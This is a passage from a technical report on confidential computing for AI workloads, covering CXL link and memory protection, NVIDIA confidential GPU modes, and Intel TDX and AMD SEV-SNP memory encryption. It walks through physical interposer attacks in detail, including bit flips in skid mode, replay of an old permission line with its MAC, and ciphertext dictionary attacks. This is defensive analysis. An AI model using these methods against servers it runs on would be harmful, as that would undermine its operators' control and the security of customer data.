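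The interposer flips the ciphertext bit that separates 0 from 1, as in the earlier example, and corrects the CRC. The processor receives `allow=1`, and the program approves the request. The MAC arrives up to 140 nanoseconds later, and the check fails.

The receiver then drops the remaining flits, reports the error and rejects all further protected traffic until the link resets. The device has to erase its unencrypted data or block access to it. At the reset, both ends clear their keys, and software has to set up a new connection. These steps don't undo what the program has already done. A terabyte of weights could not leave the server in 140 nanoseconds, but the program might have time to write the approval to ordinary memory or send a command to a network card. Whether that does lasting harm depends on how quickly the rest of the system stops after the error.

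The attack would be difficult to carry out. The addresses are encrypted, so the attacker has to work out from timing which flit contains the setting. An operator who controls the hypervisor could make this easier by choosing when the virtual machine runs. The attacker also gets only one attempt before the link goes down, but can try again after a restart.

An interposer could also alter traffic going to the device, so that the device stores the wrong data or writes to the wrong address before the check fails. Even a crude replay has an effect in skid mode, because the receiver decrypts the old flit with the wrong keystream and releases the resulting noise. In containment mode, the receiver would discard the flits in all of these cases before anything could use them.

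Makaram and Harriman accept that skid mode adds a security risk and advise designers to weigh it against the gain in speed. Dong, Rosenblum and Narayanasamy (2024), in *Toleo*, chose skid mode for a research system that keeps version numbers for a server rack's memory in a trusted CXL device. If a check fails, a "kill-switch" limits the damage by making the processor destroy the protected programs and their data, then shut down. Their design also relies on selective streams to get through switches, but CXL memory traffic has no such streams, so any switch on the path would have to be trusted.

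### From the link to the stored data

IDE protection ends at the device's CXL port, where the hardware decrypts the flits. A typical memory device has a controller chip connected by wires to separate memory chips. If the controller stores the data without encrypting it again, an interposer on those wires can read it. Data could also remain in a device's persistent memory after the operator removes the device from service.

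The controller is another concern. Glisse notes that all CXL memory devices available at the time contained a processor. An attacker who took control of it through a firmware bug could read the memory of every virtual machine using the device. IDE would not prevent this, because the controller is a legitimate endpoint of the link.

### What the TEE Security Protocol adds

The CXL Consortium addressed these problems with the TEE Security Protocol (TSP) in CXL 3.1, released in November 2023. *Introducing Compute Express Link (CXL) 3.1* (Das Sharma and Wagh, 2023) describes TSP as a way to bring directly attached memory devices inside a confidential virtual machine's trust boundary. Like TDISP, TSP has a locked configuration and an error state for security breaches.

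The central requirement is that stored data be encrypted, and the CXL Consortium's *Compliance chapter additions for TSP* (2024) lets either the processor or the device encrypt it. If the processor does, the device receives only ciphertext, which a compromised controller can't read. If the device does, the wires to its memory chips carry ciphertext, but the controller handles unencrypted data, so the customer has to trust the controller's firmware.

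With encryption in the device, software can assign separate keys to different virtual machines or address ranges, and delete a key when a customer leaves. In one of the Consortium's tests, software writes a known pattern, clears the key and reads the address again. The device must not return the pattern. With its keys deleted, a discarded module would contain only ciphertext that nobody could decrypt.

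TSP also separates confidential virtual machines from other software on the same server. A request from a confidential virtual machine has its own command code, and the device records whether each piece of memory belongs to one. Another test shows how this works with all the access checks turned on:

1. A confidential virtual machine writes pattern A to an address.
2. Ordinary software tries to write pattern B to the same address, and the device drops the write.
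3. Ordinary software reads the address and gets all ones.
4. The confidential virtual machine reads the address and gets pattern A.

These access checks are optional. On a device that checks reads but not writes, ordinary software can overwrite confidential data but can't read it. When the confidential virtual machine next read that data, it would get all ones and a code showing that the memory no longer belongs to it. Because so much of TSP is optional, a customer has to check which features a device supports. The CXL Consortium's *"An Overview of the CXL 3.X Specification" Webinar Q&A Recap* explains that a CXL device has no register giving the version of the specification it follows, so the customer can't rely on a version number for this.

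TSP does not replace IDE. GVL notes in *Threat Mitigation in CXL* that software can set up TSP with IDE either on or off. If IDE is off and the device does the encryption, the data would cross the link unencrypted. An interposer could also change the command code of an ordinary read to make it look like a request from a confidential virtual machine.

Even with link and memory encryption both turned on, old data can get through. The CXL Consortium's list of required features includes encryption of stored data but no MAC or freshness check for it. Suppose an attacker with access to the device's memory chips puts back old ciphertext from when a setting was `allow=1`. If neither the device nor the processor has a check of its own, the device reads the old line and sends it to the processor under IDE with a new, valid MAC, which confirms only that the data did not change on the link. To detect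 the replay, the system would need a record of the latest version, for example in an integrity tree whose root stays on the processor.

TSP also doesn't cover memory behind switches. The CXL Consortium's *Add support for HDM-DB targets with TSP* (2024) extends the protocol to directly attached accelerators that use CXL memory, but it assumes no attackers between the two ends. For memory behind a switch, it suggests that the processor may have to encrypt the data itself so that the switch never has it unencrypted. It leaves the details to a future version of TSP.

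## Which connections do NVIDIA's confidential GPUs encrypt?

NVIDIA has built a confidential mode into three generations of GPUs: Hopper (the H100 and H200), Blackwell (including the B200 and B300) and Rubin. It sells Rubin GPUs together with its own Vera processors in a 72-GPU rack called the Vera Rubin NVL72. The three generations protect different connections:

| Connection | Hopper, one GPU | Hopper, eight GPUs | Blackwell B200 and B300 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
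|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor to GPU | AES-GCM through a bounce buffer | AES-GCM through a bounce buffer | AES-GCM through a bounce buffer, as of mid-2026 | Protected, according to NVIDIA; method not stated |
| GPU to GPU over NVLink | Not available | Plaintext | Encrypted in hardware, for up to eight GPUs | Protected across the rack, according to NVIDIA; method not stated |
| GPU to the memory in its package | Plaintext | Plaintext | Plaintext | Protected, according to NVIDIA; method not stated |

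### The bounce-buffer path, step by step

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, researchers from IBM and Ohio State University traced how an H100 exchanges data with a confidential virtual machine through the bounce buffer. Model weights take this path:

1. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the confidential virtual machine, opens an SPDM session with a control processor on the GPU. The two agree on a master secret and derive 44 keys from it. Of these, 32 belong to the GPU's eight copy engines, the units that move data in and out of its memory. Each copy engine has separate keys for each direction, and separate keys for applications and for the driver.
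2. Software in the virtual machine encrypts a piece of the weights with AES-GCM and places the ciphertext and its MAC in the bounce buffer.
3. The software sends the GPU a command to collect the piece, and a copy engine reads the ciphertext over PCIe.
4. The copy engine checks the MAC, decrypts the piece and writes the plain weights into the compute protected region, the part of GPU memory that outsiders can't access.

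Results return by the same path. The copy engine encrypts them before they leave the protected region, and software in the virtual machine decrypts them.

Part of this account is inference, because the NVIDIA software that moves an application's data is closed-source. The researchers could see which keys it requested and when it called OpenSSL, a common encryption library, but not everything in between. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) later supported their reading with a measurement. Copying 8.25 GiB from a B200 to the processor involved 17,505 calls to OpenSSL's decryption code, which together processed slightly more than that amount. Each call decrypted about 517 kilobytes, the size of one bounce buffer. At that size, a model with a trillion one-byte weights would be sent to the GPUs in about two million pieces.

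The encryption protects data on the PCIe link and in any PCIe switches it passes through. The ciphertext also sits in system memory, where the hypervisor can read and overwrite it. An attacker at any of these points gets AES-GCM ciphertext and can't alter it without causing a MAC failure.

The PCIe packets that carry the ciphertext don't use IDE, however, so an interposer can read their addresses and lengths and send the GPU forged requests to read its memory. A firewall on the GPU therefore blocks outside access to the protected memory region and to most of the GPU's control registers. The IBM and Ohio State researchers tested the register blocking by reading all of the roughly 4.2 million positions in an H100's register space. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. NVIDIA has not published what those registers do, so outsiders can't judge whether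 the exposure matters.

### How the counters stop a replay

The copy engine keeps its own IV and advances it after each piece it decrypts. If an interposer replays the seventh piece of the weights in place of the eighth, the copy engine checks it with the eighth IV, and the MAC doesn't match.

Several channels, or queues of work, can share a copy engine and its keys. Each channel keeps its own pair of IVs, one per direction, so that traffic on one channel doesn't change the count on another. Because the channels share keys, no two of them may ever use the same IV.

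NVIDIA's software normally replaces a key before its IVs run out, but NVIDIA (2025) reported in its release notes for driver 580 that key replacement did not work on Blackwell or in Hopper's eight-GPU mode. In that Hopper mode, transfers fail once the IVs run out, the application crashes, and the customer has to restart the virtual machine to get new keys. Crashing is safer than reusing an IV because it interrupts the customer's work but reveals nothing. A counter that used all 96 bits of the IV would never run out in practice, so the part that changes is presumably much shorter.

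### What the bounce buffer leaves exposed

NVIDIA added encryption to existing software that sends many kinds of messages between processor and GPU, and some of these messages are only partly protected. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* examined a dump of the shared memory through which the driver sends commands to the GPU's control processor. The contents of each command were encrypted, but the command queue's headers and a table of the addresses of all its entries were not. An attacker who can read the shared memory can therefore see when the driver issues commands, and one who can write to it can change the pointers that mark the next command to read, which might make the GPU skip or repeat a command.

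The GPU's security processor, SEC2, can decrypt data and verify MACs, but it can't encrypt. When it finishes erasing a block of GPU memory, for example, it reports this with an unprotected signal in shared memory. An attacker could forge the signal to make the driver treat memory as erased when it isn't. The erase commands carry a MAC, so the attacker can read them but not change them.

These gaps reveal what the GPU is doing and when, and in the worst case let an attacker disturb the order of operations, but none of them exposes weights or prompts directly. The researchers reported the gaps to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the headers and signals too. Their tests used an H100 with drivers 550 and 570, so later software may behave differently.

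### Direct transfer, and which path servers use now

With TDISP and IDE, the GPU reads and writes private memory directly, and the PCIe ports encrypt the traffic, including commands, pointers and completion signals. This would close most of the gaps above. IDE also authenticates packet headers, so an interposer couldn't forge a request to the GPU.

With direct transfer, IDE protects data only between the two PCIe ports, so the data's safety in system memory depends on the processor's own memory encryption. Data in a bounce buffer, by contrast, has a MAC and a counter even on the memory bus. This advantage is limited, though, because the weights also sit in the virtual machine's private memory before software encrypts them for the GPU.

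Hopper GPUs support only the bounce buffer. For Blackwell, Nertney and Mandakolathur describe direct transfer as an alternative, provided that the processor, firmware and driver support it and that any PCIe switch in between passes IDE traffic through. Elsewhere in the same document they describe it as a future feature, which is consistent with NVIDIA's driver notes. The notes for driver 580, published the same month as that document, list only bounce-buffer modes. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the notes for driver 590 still listed no other modes for Hopper or Blackwell.

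Driver 595 had not changed this by June 2026. Asad and Grunseid found that their B200 server used bounce buffers, with NVIDIA's driver managing them rather than Linux's general-purpose mechanism. That same month, Verma and Drean (2026) wrote in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that TDISP still lacked support in software such as the Linux kernel. They work for Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models on confidential GPUs. A customer who rented a confidential Blackwell server in mid-2026 should therefore have assumed that its PCIe traffic went through bounce buffers, even though the hardware could do more.

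### Why GPU memory is treated differently

Sources disagree about whether NVIDIA encrypts GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid write that confidential computing keeps weights encrypted the whole time, including in GPU memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which also suggests that the GPU encrypts its memory. But Verma and Drean write that the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) holds unencrypted data.

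Verma and Drean correctly say that NVIDIA does not encrypt the HBM in its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. NVIDIA considers memory inside the package safe from common physical attack tools such as interposers. Asad and Grunseid list PCIe copies, commands and NVLink among the boundaries that NVIDIA encrypts, but they do not list HBM.

An attacker can insert an interposer into a server's DIMM socket, but the wires between a GPU and its HBM never leave the package. NVIDIA's threat model excludes attacks that open the package.

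NVIDIA protects HBM with access control instead. The firewall blocks requests from outside the GPU for the protected region. A compute unit that has used protected memory can no longer access memory outside the region, so a program can't copy secrets to where the operator could read them. Copy engines can move data out, but they encrypt it first. When the operator resets the GPU to give it to another customer, the GPU deletes the session keys and wipes its memory before making it visible again.

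One Blackwell product shows that encryption of video memory traffic depends on whether the memory is inside the GPU package. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition has its video memory in separate chips outside the package, and NVIDIA states that the GPU encrypts its traffic with them. An interposer between the GPU and those chips would capture ciphertext. NVIDIA's release notes do not name the algorithm or mention a MAC or freshness check, so it is unclear whether the GPU would detect altered or replayed data.

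### Hopper's Protected PCIe mode

NVIDIA at first treated both NVLink and the NVSwitch chips that connect the GPUs as untrusted. Hopper has no encryption hardware on its NVLink ports, so data for another GPU must go through the copy engines. The sending GPU encrypts the data and places it in a small unprotected part of GPU memory, which acts as a second bounce buffer, and the receiving GPU copies and decrypts it.

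NVIDIA says this detour added delay and could slow some programs. It therefore introduced Protected PCIe mode, which treats NVLink as trusted. The GPUs send their data over NVLink as plaintext, and only the PCIe traffic remains encrypted.

NVIDIA released the mode for servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs and four NVSwitches. One confidential virtual machine must have all twelve chips, so no other customer shares the switches. Attestation covers the GPUs and switches but not the wires between them. Covering the switches matters because they handle unencrypted data.

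An interposer on one of those wires could read everything that crosses it. When GPUs split each layer of a model, they exchange partial results after every layer for every token the model produces. This traffic contains a detailed record of how the model processed a user's prompt. It would include weights too if software copied them from one GPU to another. The data also has no AES-GCM MAC, because it doesn't pass through the copy engines, so an active interposer could change the results.

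Replying to a customer in the developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, NVIDIA confirmed that a physical attack could compromise NVLink data. It listed three practical obstacles. NVLink is proprietary, so analyzers for it are hard to obtain. An attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to attach one. The added hardware might also disturb the signals enough for the customer to notice errors or lower speed.

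These obstacles would stop a technician with an ordinary PCIe analyzer. They are weaker against a government agency or another organization that can build its own equipment and has the operator's help. A Hopper customer worried about such an attacker can use one GPU per virtual machine, which avoids NVLink but limits the model to what fits in that GPU's memory.

### NVLink encryption on Blackwell

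Blackwell has encryption hardware for NVLink. According to an answer in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, the hardware runs at or near the speed of the link, so NVIDIA no longer had to choose between speed and encryption as it did with Hopper. The switches are outside the trust boundary again. According to Verma and Drean, they can't work on plain data, so data stays encrypted from one GPU to the other and the switch forwards ciphertext. An interposer on either side of the switch, or a compromised switch, should get no plain data.

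Encrypted NVLink reached customers later than the chips. NVIDIA's August 2025 white paper describes a mode with encrypted NVLink for up to eight GPUs, but the release notes from the same month limit each confidential virtual machine to one Blackwell GPU. A customer in the forum thread first reported that NVLink didn't appear in a confidential machine with eight GPUs, then confirmed that eight B200s worked with full NVLink encryption on driver 590. By mid-2026, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* listed support on the B200 and B300.

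NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container software limit how a provider can divide a server among customers. If a confidential virtual machine uses more than one GPU, the provider must assign it every GPU on the server. A customer who needs four GPUs on an eight-GPU server would therefore have to take all eight.

NVIDIA has published very little about how the encryption works. Asad and Grunseid give its name as Multi-Party Trust NVLink encryption. The customer on the forum asked for documentation and could find none, and the answer pointed only to future release notes. NVIDIA's white paper, release notes and product pages leave out the details that determine what an active interposer could do:

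- the algorithm, its mode and the length of the key
- whether each message has a MAC, and how long it is
- whether the GPUs count messages to detect a replay
- whether each pair of GPUs has its own key, and how often the keys change
- which parts of a packet stay readable for the switch

NVIDIA's statements about PCIe don't fill these gaps. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPUs use 256-bit AES-GCM on all paths in and out, but they are discussing PCIe analyzers there, and the claim can't be literally true of NVLink on Hopper, whose traffic they describe as unencrypted. AES-GCM is a plausible choice for Blackwell's NVLink too, but their statement doesn't establish that NVLink uses it.

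Performance measurements don't settle the question either. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced the bandwidth of copy-engine transfers by about 11%. That loss could come from MACs sent with the data or from encryption hardware that is slightly slower than the link.

The missing details determine whether the GPUs would detect a replay. Suppose GPU 2 sends GPU 5 a partial result for the tenth token, and an interposer substitutes the ciphertext of the ninth token's result. If the GPUs use a MAC with a message count, as they do over PCIe, GPU 5 detects the swap. If they use deterministic encryption without a MAC, GPU 5 decrypts the old result and continues, and the model's answer is wrong but no error is reported. NVIDIA may well prevent this, since it lists replay among the threats it defends against, but outsiders can't verify that from the public documents.

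### Functions that stop working

Encryption also prevents the switches from combining data for the GPUs. When GPUs split a layer, each one ends up with a partial sum, and all of them need the total. An NVSwitch can normally add the partial sums and send the total to every GPU, using a feature called multicast. On a confidential Blackwell server, the switch has only ciphertext, which it can't decrypt or add, so the GPUs have to exchange their data and do the addition themselves. Programs that rely on multicast need changes, and NVIDIA has rewritten part of SGLang, a popular program for running language models, to use ordinary shared GPU memory instead.

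It is less clear whether Hopper keeps multicast. Verma and Drean contrast Hopper with Blackwell because the switches are trusted with unencrypted data in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode. That trust makes multicast possible in principle, but NVIDIA lists six multicast functions as unsupported in that mode in driver 580.

Confidential mode also disables GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory without involving the processor. The network card is outside the trust boundary, so it can't be allowed to read unencrypted data in the protected region. Data for another server has to go back through the bounce buffer to the virtual machine, which can encrypt it for the network. This affects training runs and large models that span several servers.

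In Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, GPUs can exchange data directly over NVLink but not over PCIe, and separate programs can't use NVIDIA's usual method of sharing GPU memory. In both generations, NVIDIA restricts profiling tools and precise timers because an attacker could use them to infer what a program is doing.

### Vera Rubin's rack-scale protection

Blackwell's eight-GPU limit matches a single server, but the largest models run on more GPUs. The Vera Rubin NVL72 connects 72 GPUs and 36 processors through NVLink in one rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the GPUs, processors and interconnects as a single security domain. Traffic that would have to leave a Blackwell server's protected NVLink connections could then stay on protected links within the rack.

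In August 2026, NVIDIA described the platform as ramping into full production, so customers may soon depend on this protection. Its product pages give no more detail about the encryption than they do for Blackwell. The pages don't specify whether the NVLink switches are trusted, whether several customers can share a rack, or how the GPUs detect altered and replayed messages. NVIDIA also promises to protect GPU memory, but that could mean access control, as on Hopper and Blackwell, rather than encryption.

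## What does server memory encryption protect, with and without integrity?

A server's main memory is on DIMMs, where an interposer can reach it, so Intel and AMD processors encrypt the data they store there. The encryption works well against a thief who removes a DIMM and reads it elsewhere, because the thief gets one snapshot of ciphertext and the keys stay in the processor. It works less well against an interposer that stays on the bus while the server runs.

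### A function of key, address and data

Intel's basic scheme, Total Memory Encryption (TME), uses one key for a processor's whole memory. An extension, TME-MK (multi-key), lets software choose a key for each page of memory, typically 4 kilobytes. TDX builds on this extension. When the hypervisor creates a confidential virtual machine, the TDX module, which is Intel software isolated from the hypervisor, has the encryption hardware generate a random key for that machine. The key never leaves that hardware, according to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023).

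The AES-XTS formula in the first section combines each 16-byte block with a value T derived from its address, called the "tweak". The memory controller encrypts the data with one key, k<sub>1</sub>, and uses another, k<sub>2</sub>, to calculate the tweak:

T = E<sub>k2</sub>(address)

A 64-byte line of memory has four such blocks, each with its own tweak. The ciphertext depends only on the two keys, the address and the data.

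Including the address means that the same data at two addresses gives two different ciphertexts, so an observer can't find empty stretches of memory by looking for repeats. It also prevents an attacker from moving data intact to another address. If an interposer copies a ciphertext C to an address with a different tweak, T′, the processor decrypts it as D<sub>k1</sub>(C ⊕ T′) ⊕ T′. The tweaks no longer cancel out, so the result is garbage, as Intel (2022) notes in a white paper on TME-MK.

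Total Memory Encryption can leave some memory unencrypted. Intel's *Architecture Memory Encryption Technologies Specification* (2026) allows the server's startup firmware to exclude a range of addresses, and some processors can skip encryption for everything that uses the default key. The processor may also be unable to encrypt memory behind a CXL link, so the operating system has to check a flag for each range. These gaps mostly affect ordinary software, because TDX puts private data only in regions that have encryption.

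### The pattern A, B, A

Suppose a confidential virtual machine keeps a one-byte flag at a fixed address, and the other 15 bytes in the block don't change. The program sets the flag to 0, then to 1, then back to 0, and an interposer records what the processor writes each time. The last column shows what it would record if the encryption also used a counter, as AES-GCM does on a PCIe link:

| Write | Flag | Ciphertext with AES-XTS | Ciphertext with a counter |
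|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | A |
| 2 | 1 | B | B |
| 3 | 0 | A | C |

Suppose a program writes a flag to the same address three times, as 0, then 1, then 0. With AES-XTS, the third ciphertext equals the first because the keys, address and data are the same. An observer can therefore tell that the value changed and then changed back, even without knowing anything about the program. If the observer also knows that the flag started at 0, they learn its value at every step. The starting value isn't hard to guess, since programs commonly clear memory to zero before using it.

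If a write leaves the ciphertext unchanged, an observer can conclude that the value stayed the same, according to AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Effects of Ciphertext Visibility under AMD SEV* (2022). The pattern of changes across several addresses may also help the observer guess which software is running.

Over time, an attacker can build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to values. Each dictionary works for only one 16-byte block and one key, and 2 TB of memory has more than 100 billion blocks, so the attacker has to choose which blocks to target. The attack is still practical, and Intel (2025) includes its Xeon 6 processors among those on which researchers have carried it out.

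The interposer can record only what reaches the bus. Data in the processor's caches is unencrypted but stays inside the package, so if the flag went from 0 to 1 and back while in a cache, the interposer would not record the change. An attacker who also controls the hypervisor may be able to force the caches to write their contents to memory more often.

Model weights are a poor target for a dictionary attack because software normally writes them once and then only reads them, and a block of 16 one-byte weights can have 2<sup>128</sup> values. If the same virtual machine loaded the same model at the same addresses twice, an observer could tell it was the same model, but not what the weights were. Small values that change often are much more exposed, and some of them protect the weights.

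AMD gives the example of ECDSA, a common method for digital signatures. The software works through a secret number one bit at a time. At each step it has two values in memory, which it swaps if the bit is 1 and writes back unchanged if the bit is 0. Careful programmers make both cases take the same time to prevent timing leaks, but the ciphertext at those two addresses still changes only when the bit is 1. An attacker who can record the ciphertext at every step may be able to recover the secret number and use it to get the signing key.

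### What software can do about it

AMD's remedy for the signature code is to write the results of each swap to a new address. The ciphertext then changes whether or not the values did. For other data, AMD suggests several ways to make the contents of a block different at every write:

- **Padding:** The program stores 8 bytes of data next to 8 bytes of random numbers or a counter. A counter should start from a random value, so that the padding doesn't repeat when the program reuses the memory.
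- **Masking:** The program combines a larger piece of data, such as 128 bytes, with a fresh 16-byte random value before each write and stores that value elsewhere. This takes less extra memory than padding.
- **Alignment:** The program keeps a secret within one block. If an 8-byte secret starts at the last byte of a block, that byte has only 256 possible values. When the rest of the block is constant, the attacker needs a dictionary of just 256 entries to find it.

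In *Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing*, Intel (2026) recommends countering dictionary attacks by adding random data to blocks with few possible values, but warns that doing this once isn't enough. If a program adds random bytes to a flag and never changes them, the ciphertext still follows the pattern A, B, A when the flag changes and then changes back. The random bytes make the dictionary larger but don't eliminate it. The program has to change them on every write, which takes extra storage.

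This advice leaves the work to software developers, who would have to find every sensitive value in their own code, in the libraries they use and in the operating system. Hardware can do this work automatically for small amounts of data. For example, when a virtual machine pauses on a recent AMD processor, the processor can disguise the virtual machine's registers with a value that changes every time, then save them to memory. AMD doesn't do the same for the rest of memory.

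### Logical integrity: a mark that restrains software

With AES-XTS alone, the processor can't detect changes to the data. TDX therefore adds a check to private memory, in one of two modes. The simpler mode, logical integrity, combines encryption with an ownership mark.

On most platforms with this mode, the memory controller keeps one bit for each 64-byte line. It sets the bit to 1 when a confidential virtual machine or the TDX module writes the line with a private key, and clears it to 0 when any other software writes there. Intel (2025), in the specification for the TDX module, describes what follows from an unauthorized write. Suppose the hypervisor overwrites the line that contains the permission setting from the first section:

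1. The memory controller lets the write through but clears the ownership bit, because the hypervisor can't use the virtual machine's key.
2. The virtual machine reads the line. The controller finds a 0 where it expects a 1, so it returns all zeros and marks the line as "poisoned".
3. The TDX module stops the virtual machine and never lets it run again.

If the TDX module itself reads a poisoned line, TDX shuts down on the whole server. If the hypervisor reads private memory, it gets zeros rather than ciphertext, so it can't look for the pattern A, B, A without an interposer.

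Some platforms keep the ownership bits in a separate table instead, with one bit for each 4-kilobyte page. On these platforms, the memory controller discards writes from outside software, so the private data survives.

The ownership bit has no such effect on an interposer. When each line has its own bit, the processor typically stores it on the DIMM, in the extra memory for error-correcting codes (ECC). An interposer can change the ciphertext on its way to the processor and leave the bit at 1. The error-correcting code covers both the ciphertext and the bit, but like the CRC on a CXL link, it uses no key, so an attacker can calculate a code that matches the altered line.

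The attacker can't control what altered ciphertext decrypts to, but can put back an old block. The four blocks in a line are independent, so an interposer could replace a single 16-byte block with an earlier version and leave the other 48 bytes up to date. Logical integrity mode would not detect this.

### Cryptographic integrity: a MAC for every line

Cryptographic integrity keeps the ownership bit and adds a MAC. The memory controller computes the MAC when it writes a line, stores it in the ECC memory and checks it when it reads the line back. Intel's technical paper lists these inputs:

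| Input | Size | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext of the line | 512 bits | Detects altered data |
| Tweak | 128 bits | Detects a line copied from another address or another virtual machine |
| Metadata: the ownership bit and a "poison" bit | 2 bits | Ties the marks to the data |
| MAC key | 128 or 256 bits | Prevents anyone outside the processor from computing a valid MAC |

The processor generates the MAC key at startup. All confidential virtual machines share it, but each has its own tweak key, so a line from one virtual machine fails the MAC check in another.

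Intel's technical paper gives the length of the stored integrity value as 28 bits in some places and 29 in others. According to the TDX module specification and *Intel TDX Demystified*, the controller stores a 28-bit MAC and a separate 1-bit ownership mark, so 29 is most likely the total of the two. The figure of "at least 29b" of integrity in Intel's encryption specification would fit if it also counts the mark.

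Only the 28 bits make forgery harder, because an attacker knows that the ownership bit has to be 1. The chance that one random guess passes is

2<sup>−28</sup> = 1 / 268,435,456

or about one in 268 million. Even if the MAC did have 29 bits, the chance would only be half as large. This is far weaker than the 96-bit MAC on a PCIe link, but a failed check ends the virtual machine, so an attacker can't keep guessing while it runs. At one attempt per minute, with a restart after each, 268 million attempts would take about 510 years. A successful guess would also be of limited use, since the altered block would still decrypt to noise.

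The MAC is short because Intel stores it in the ECC bits. These bits travel over the bus with the data, so the MAC needs no extra memory or bandwidth. But the error-correcting code can't use the bits that the MAC occupies, so memory errors become harder to correct.

When the integrity check fails, the controller returns zeros instead of the altered data. A program therefore can't act on the altered data before the failure is known, whereas it could on a CXL link in skid mode. *Intel TDX Demystified* notes that cryptographic integrity detects random bit flips and tampering by someone with physical access, and that logical integrity detects neither. There is one important exception.

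### Replaying a line together with its MAC

The MAC's inputs don't include a version number, so an interposer can put back an old line along with its old MAC, and the check will pass. The permission setting shows how this works on a server with cryptographic integrity turned on.

On Monday, the virtual machine writes `allow=1`. The memory controller encrypts the line to get ciphertext C<sub>Mon</sub> and computes

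M<sub>Mon</sub> = H(K, C<sub>Mon</sub>, T, 1)

where K is the MAC key, T the tweak and 1 the ownership bit. (The poison bit is 0 throughout.) The interposer records the ciphertext, the MAC and the rest of the ECC data as they cross the bus.

On Tuesday, the owner withdraws the permission, and the virtual machine writes `allow=0` to the same address. The controller stores a new ciphertext, C<sub>Tue</sub>, with a new MAC, M<sub>Tue</sub>. When the program next reads the setting from memory, the interposer supplies Monday's recording instead. The controller repeats the calculation with these inputs:

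| Input | Where the controller gets it | Same as on Monday? |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext | From the bus, so from the interposer | Yes, it is the recording |
| Tweak | Calculated from the address and the virtual machine's tweak key | Yes, neither has changed |
| Ownership bit | From the bus, so from the interposer | Yes, it is 1 |
| MAC key | Inside the processor | Yes, until the server restarts |

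The result is M<sub>Mon</sub>, which matches the MAC the interposer supplied. The controller decrypts the line and the program reads `allow=1`, so the outside account can download the weights again without the attacker needing a key or a lucky guess.

Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues point out that the attacker has to replace the line and its MAC together. Replacing only one of them would fail.

Including a version number v in the MAC would let the controller detect the old line. Suppose it had used v = 7 on Monday and v = 8 on Tuesday. It would then check Monday's line with v = 8, and the MAC would not match. Intel's hash function takes up to 1,088 bits at a time and the present inputs use fewer than 900, so there is room for another input. But the processor needs somewhere safe to keep the current v for every line, which is the purpose of an integrity tree.

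The MAC does make replay less convenient. All 64 bytes have to come from the same write, so the attacker can't combine old and new 16-byte blocks. The setting takes up only seven bytes, so replaying it also returns the rest of its line to Monday's state, which might make the program fail. The recording becomes useless if the hypervisor moves the page to another physical address. It also becomes useless if the virtual machine shuts down, because its replacement gets new keys.

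Intel's own assessment of the two modes agrees with this:

| Threat | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Software reads private data | Protected | Protected |
| Software alters private data | Protected | Protected |
| Software replays old data | Protected | Protected |
| Physical attacker reads private data | Partly protected | Partly protected |
| Physical attacker alters private data | Not protected | Partly protected |
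| Physical attacker replays old data | Not protected | Not protected |

"Partly protected" in the row on physical reading means that AES-XTS keeps data secret only from someone who sees each ciphertext once. A customer who learns that a server has "memory integrity" needs to ask which mode it uses. Even the stronger mode doesn't provide freshness.

### AMD's page-ownership table

AMD's processors encrypt memory in much the same way. Its third-generation EPYC server processors, known as Milan, use a 128-bit key and a close relative of AES-XTS, while the next generation, Genoa, can use AES-XTS itself with a 256-bit key. Asad and colleagues explain that a customer can require the 256-bit key when starting a virtual machine. The longer key doesn't change the pattern A, B, A, because the encryption is still deterministic.

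SEV-SNP relies on controlling access to memory, rather than on a MAC, for integrity. It does this mainly with the Reverse Map Table, which has a 16-byte entry for every 4-kilobyte page and takes up about 8 GB in a server with 2 TB of memory. Each entry records which virtual machine owns the page, the address where the page should appear inside that virtual machine, and whether the virtual machine has accepted it.

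The processor checks the table whenever it translates an address for a write, or for a virtual machine's access to its private memory, although it caches recent results to save time. SEV-SNP is intended to guarantee that a virtual machine reading a private page gets either the value it last wrote or an error, according to AMD's 2020 white paper.

Suppose the hypervisor has a copy of Monday's ciphertext and wants to restore it in software. It has three options, and the table defeats each of them:

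- It can write the old ciphertext straight to the page. The table lists the virtual machine as the page's owner, so the processor blocks the write.
- It can take the page away from the virtual machine, write the old ciphertext and give the page back. The processor marks any newly assigned page as not yet accepted, so the virtual machine's next access causes an error.
- It can put the old ciphertext in a different page and redirect the virtual machine there. The new page also counts as not yet accepted, and the ciphertext would decrypt to garbage at its new address anyway.

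The protection depends on the virtual machine stopping when it gets such an error for a page it has already accepted. If it accepted the page again, the hypervisor could keep switching between the two versions.

SEV-SNP originally let the hypervisor read private pages because it would get only ciphertext. Wilke showed in a doctoral thesis on Intel's and AMD's TEEs that watching deterministic ciphertext for changes leaks information about the data. A malicious hypervisor that can read private pages can do this entirely in software.

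AMD's newer processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the memory controller from giving a virtual machine's ciphertext to other software. It has much the same effect as the zeros that TDX returns. The feature is optional, but a customer can require it when starting a virtual machine and confirm from the attestation report that it is on.

### Why these checks don't bind a device on the memory bus

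The ownership table can restrict some hardware as well as software. A network card on the PCIe bus reaches memory by sending a request to the processor, where a unit called the IOMMU translates the address. The IOMMU also checks the ownership table and blocks access to private pages unless the virtual machine has accepted the card through TDISP.

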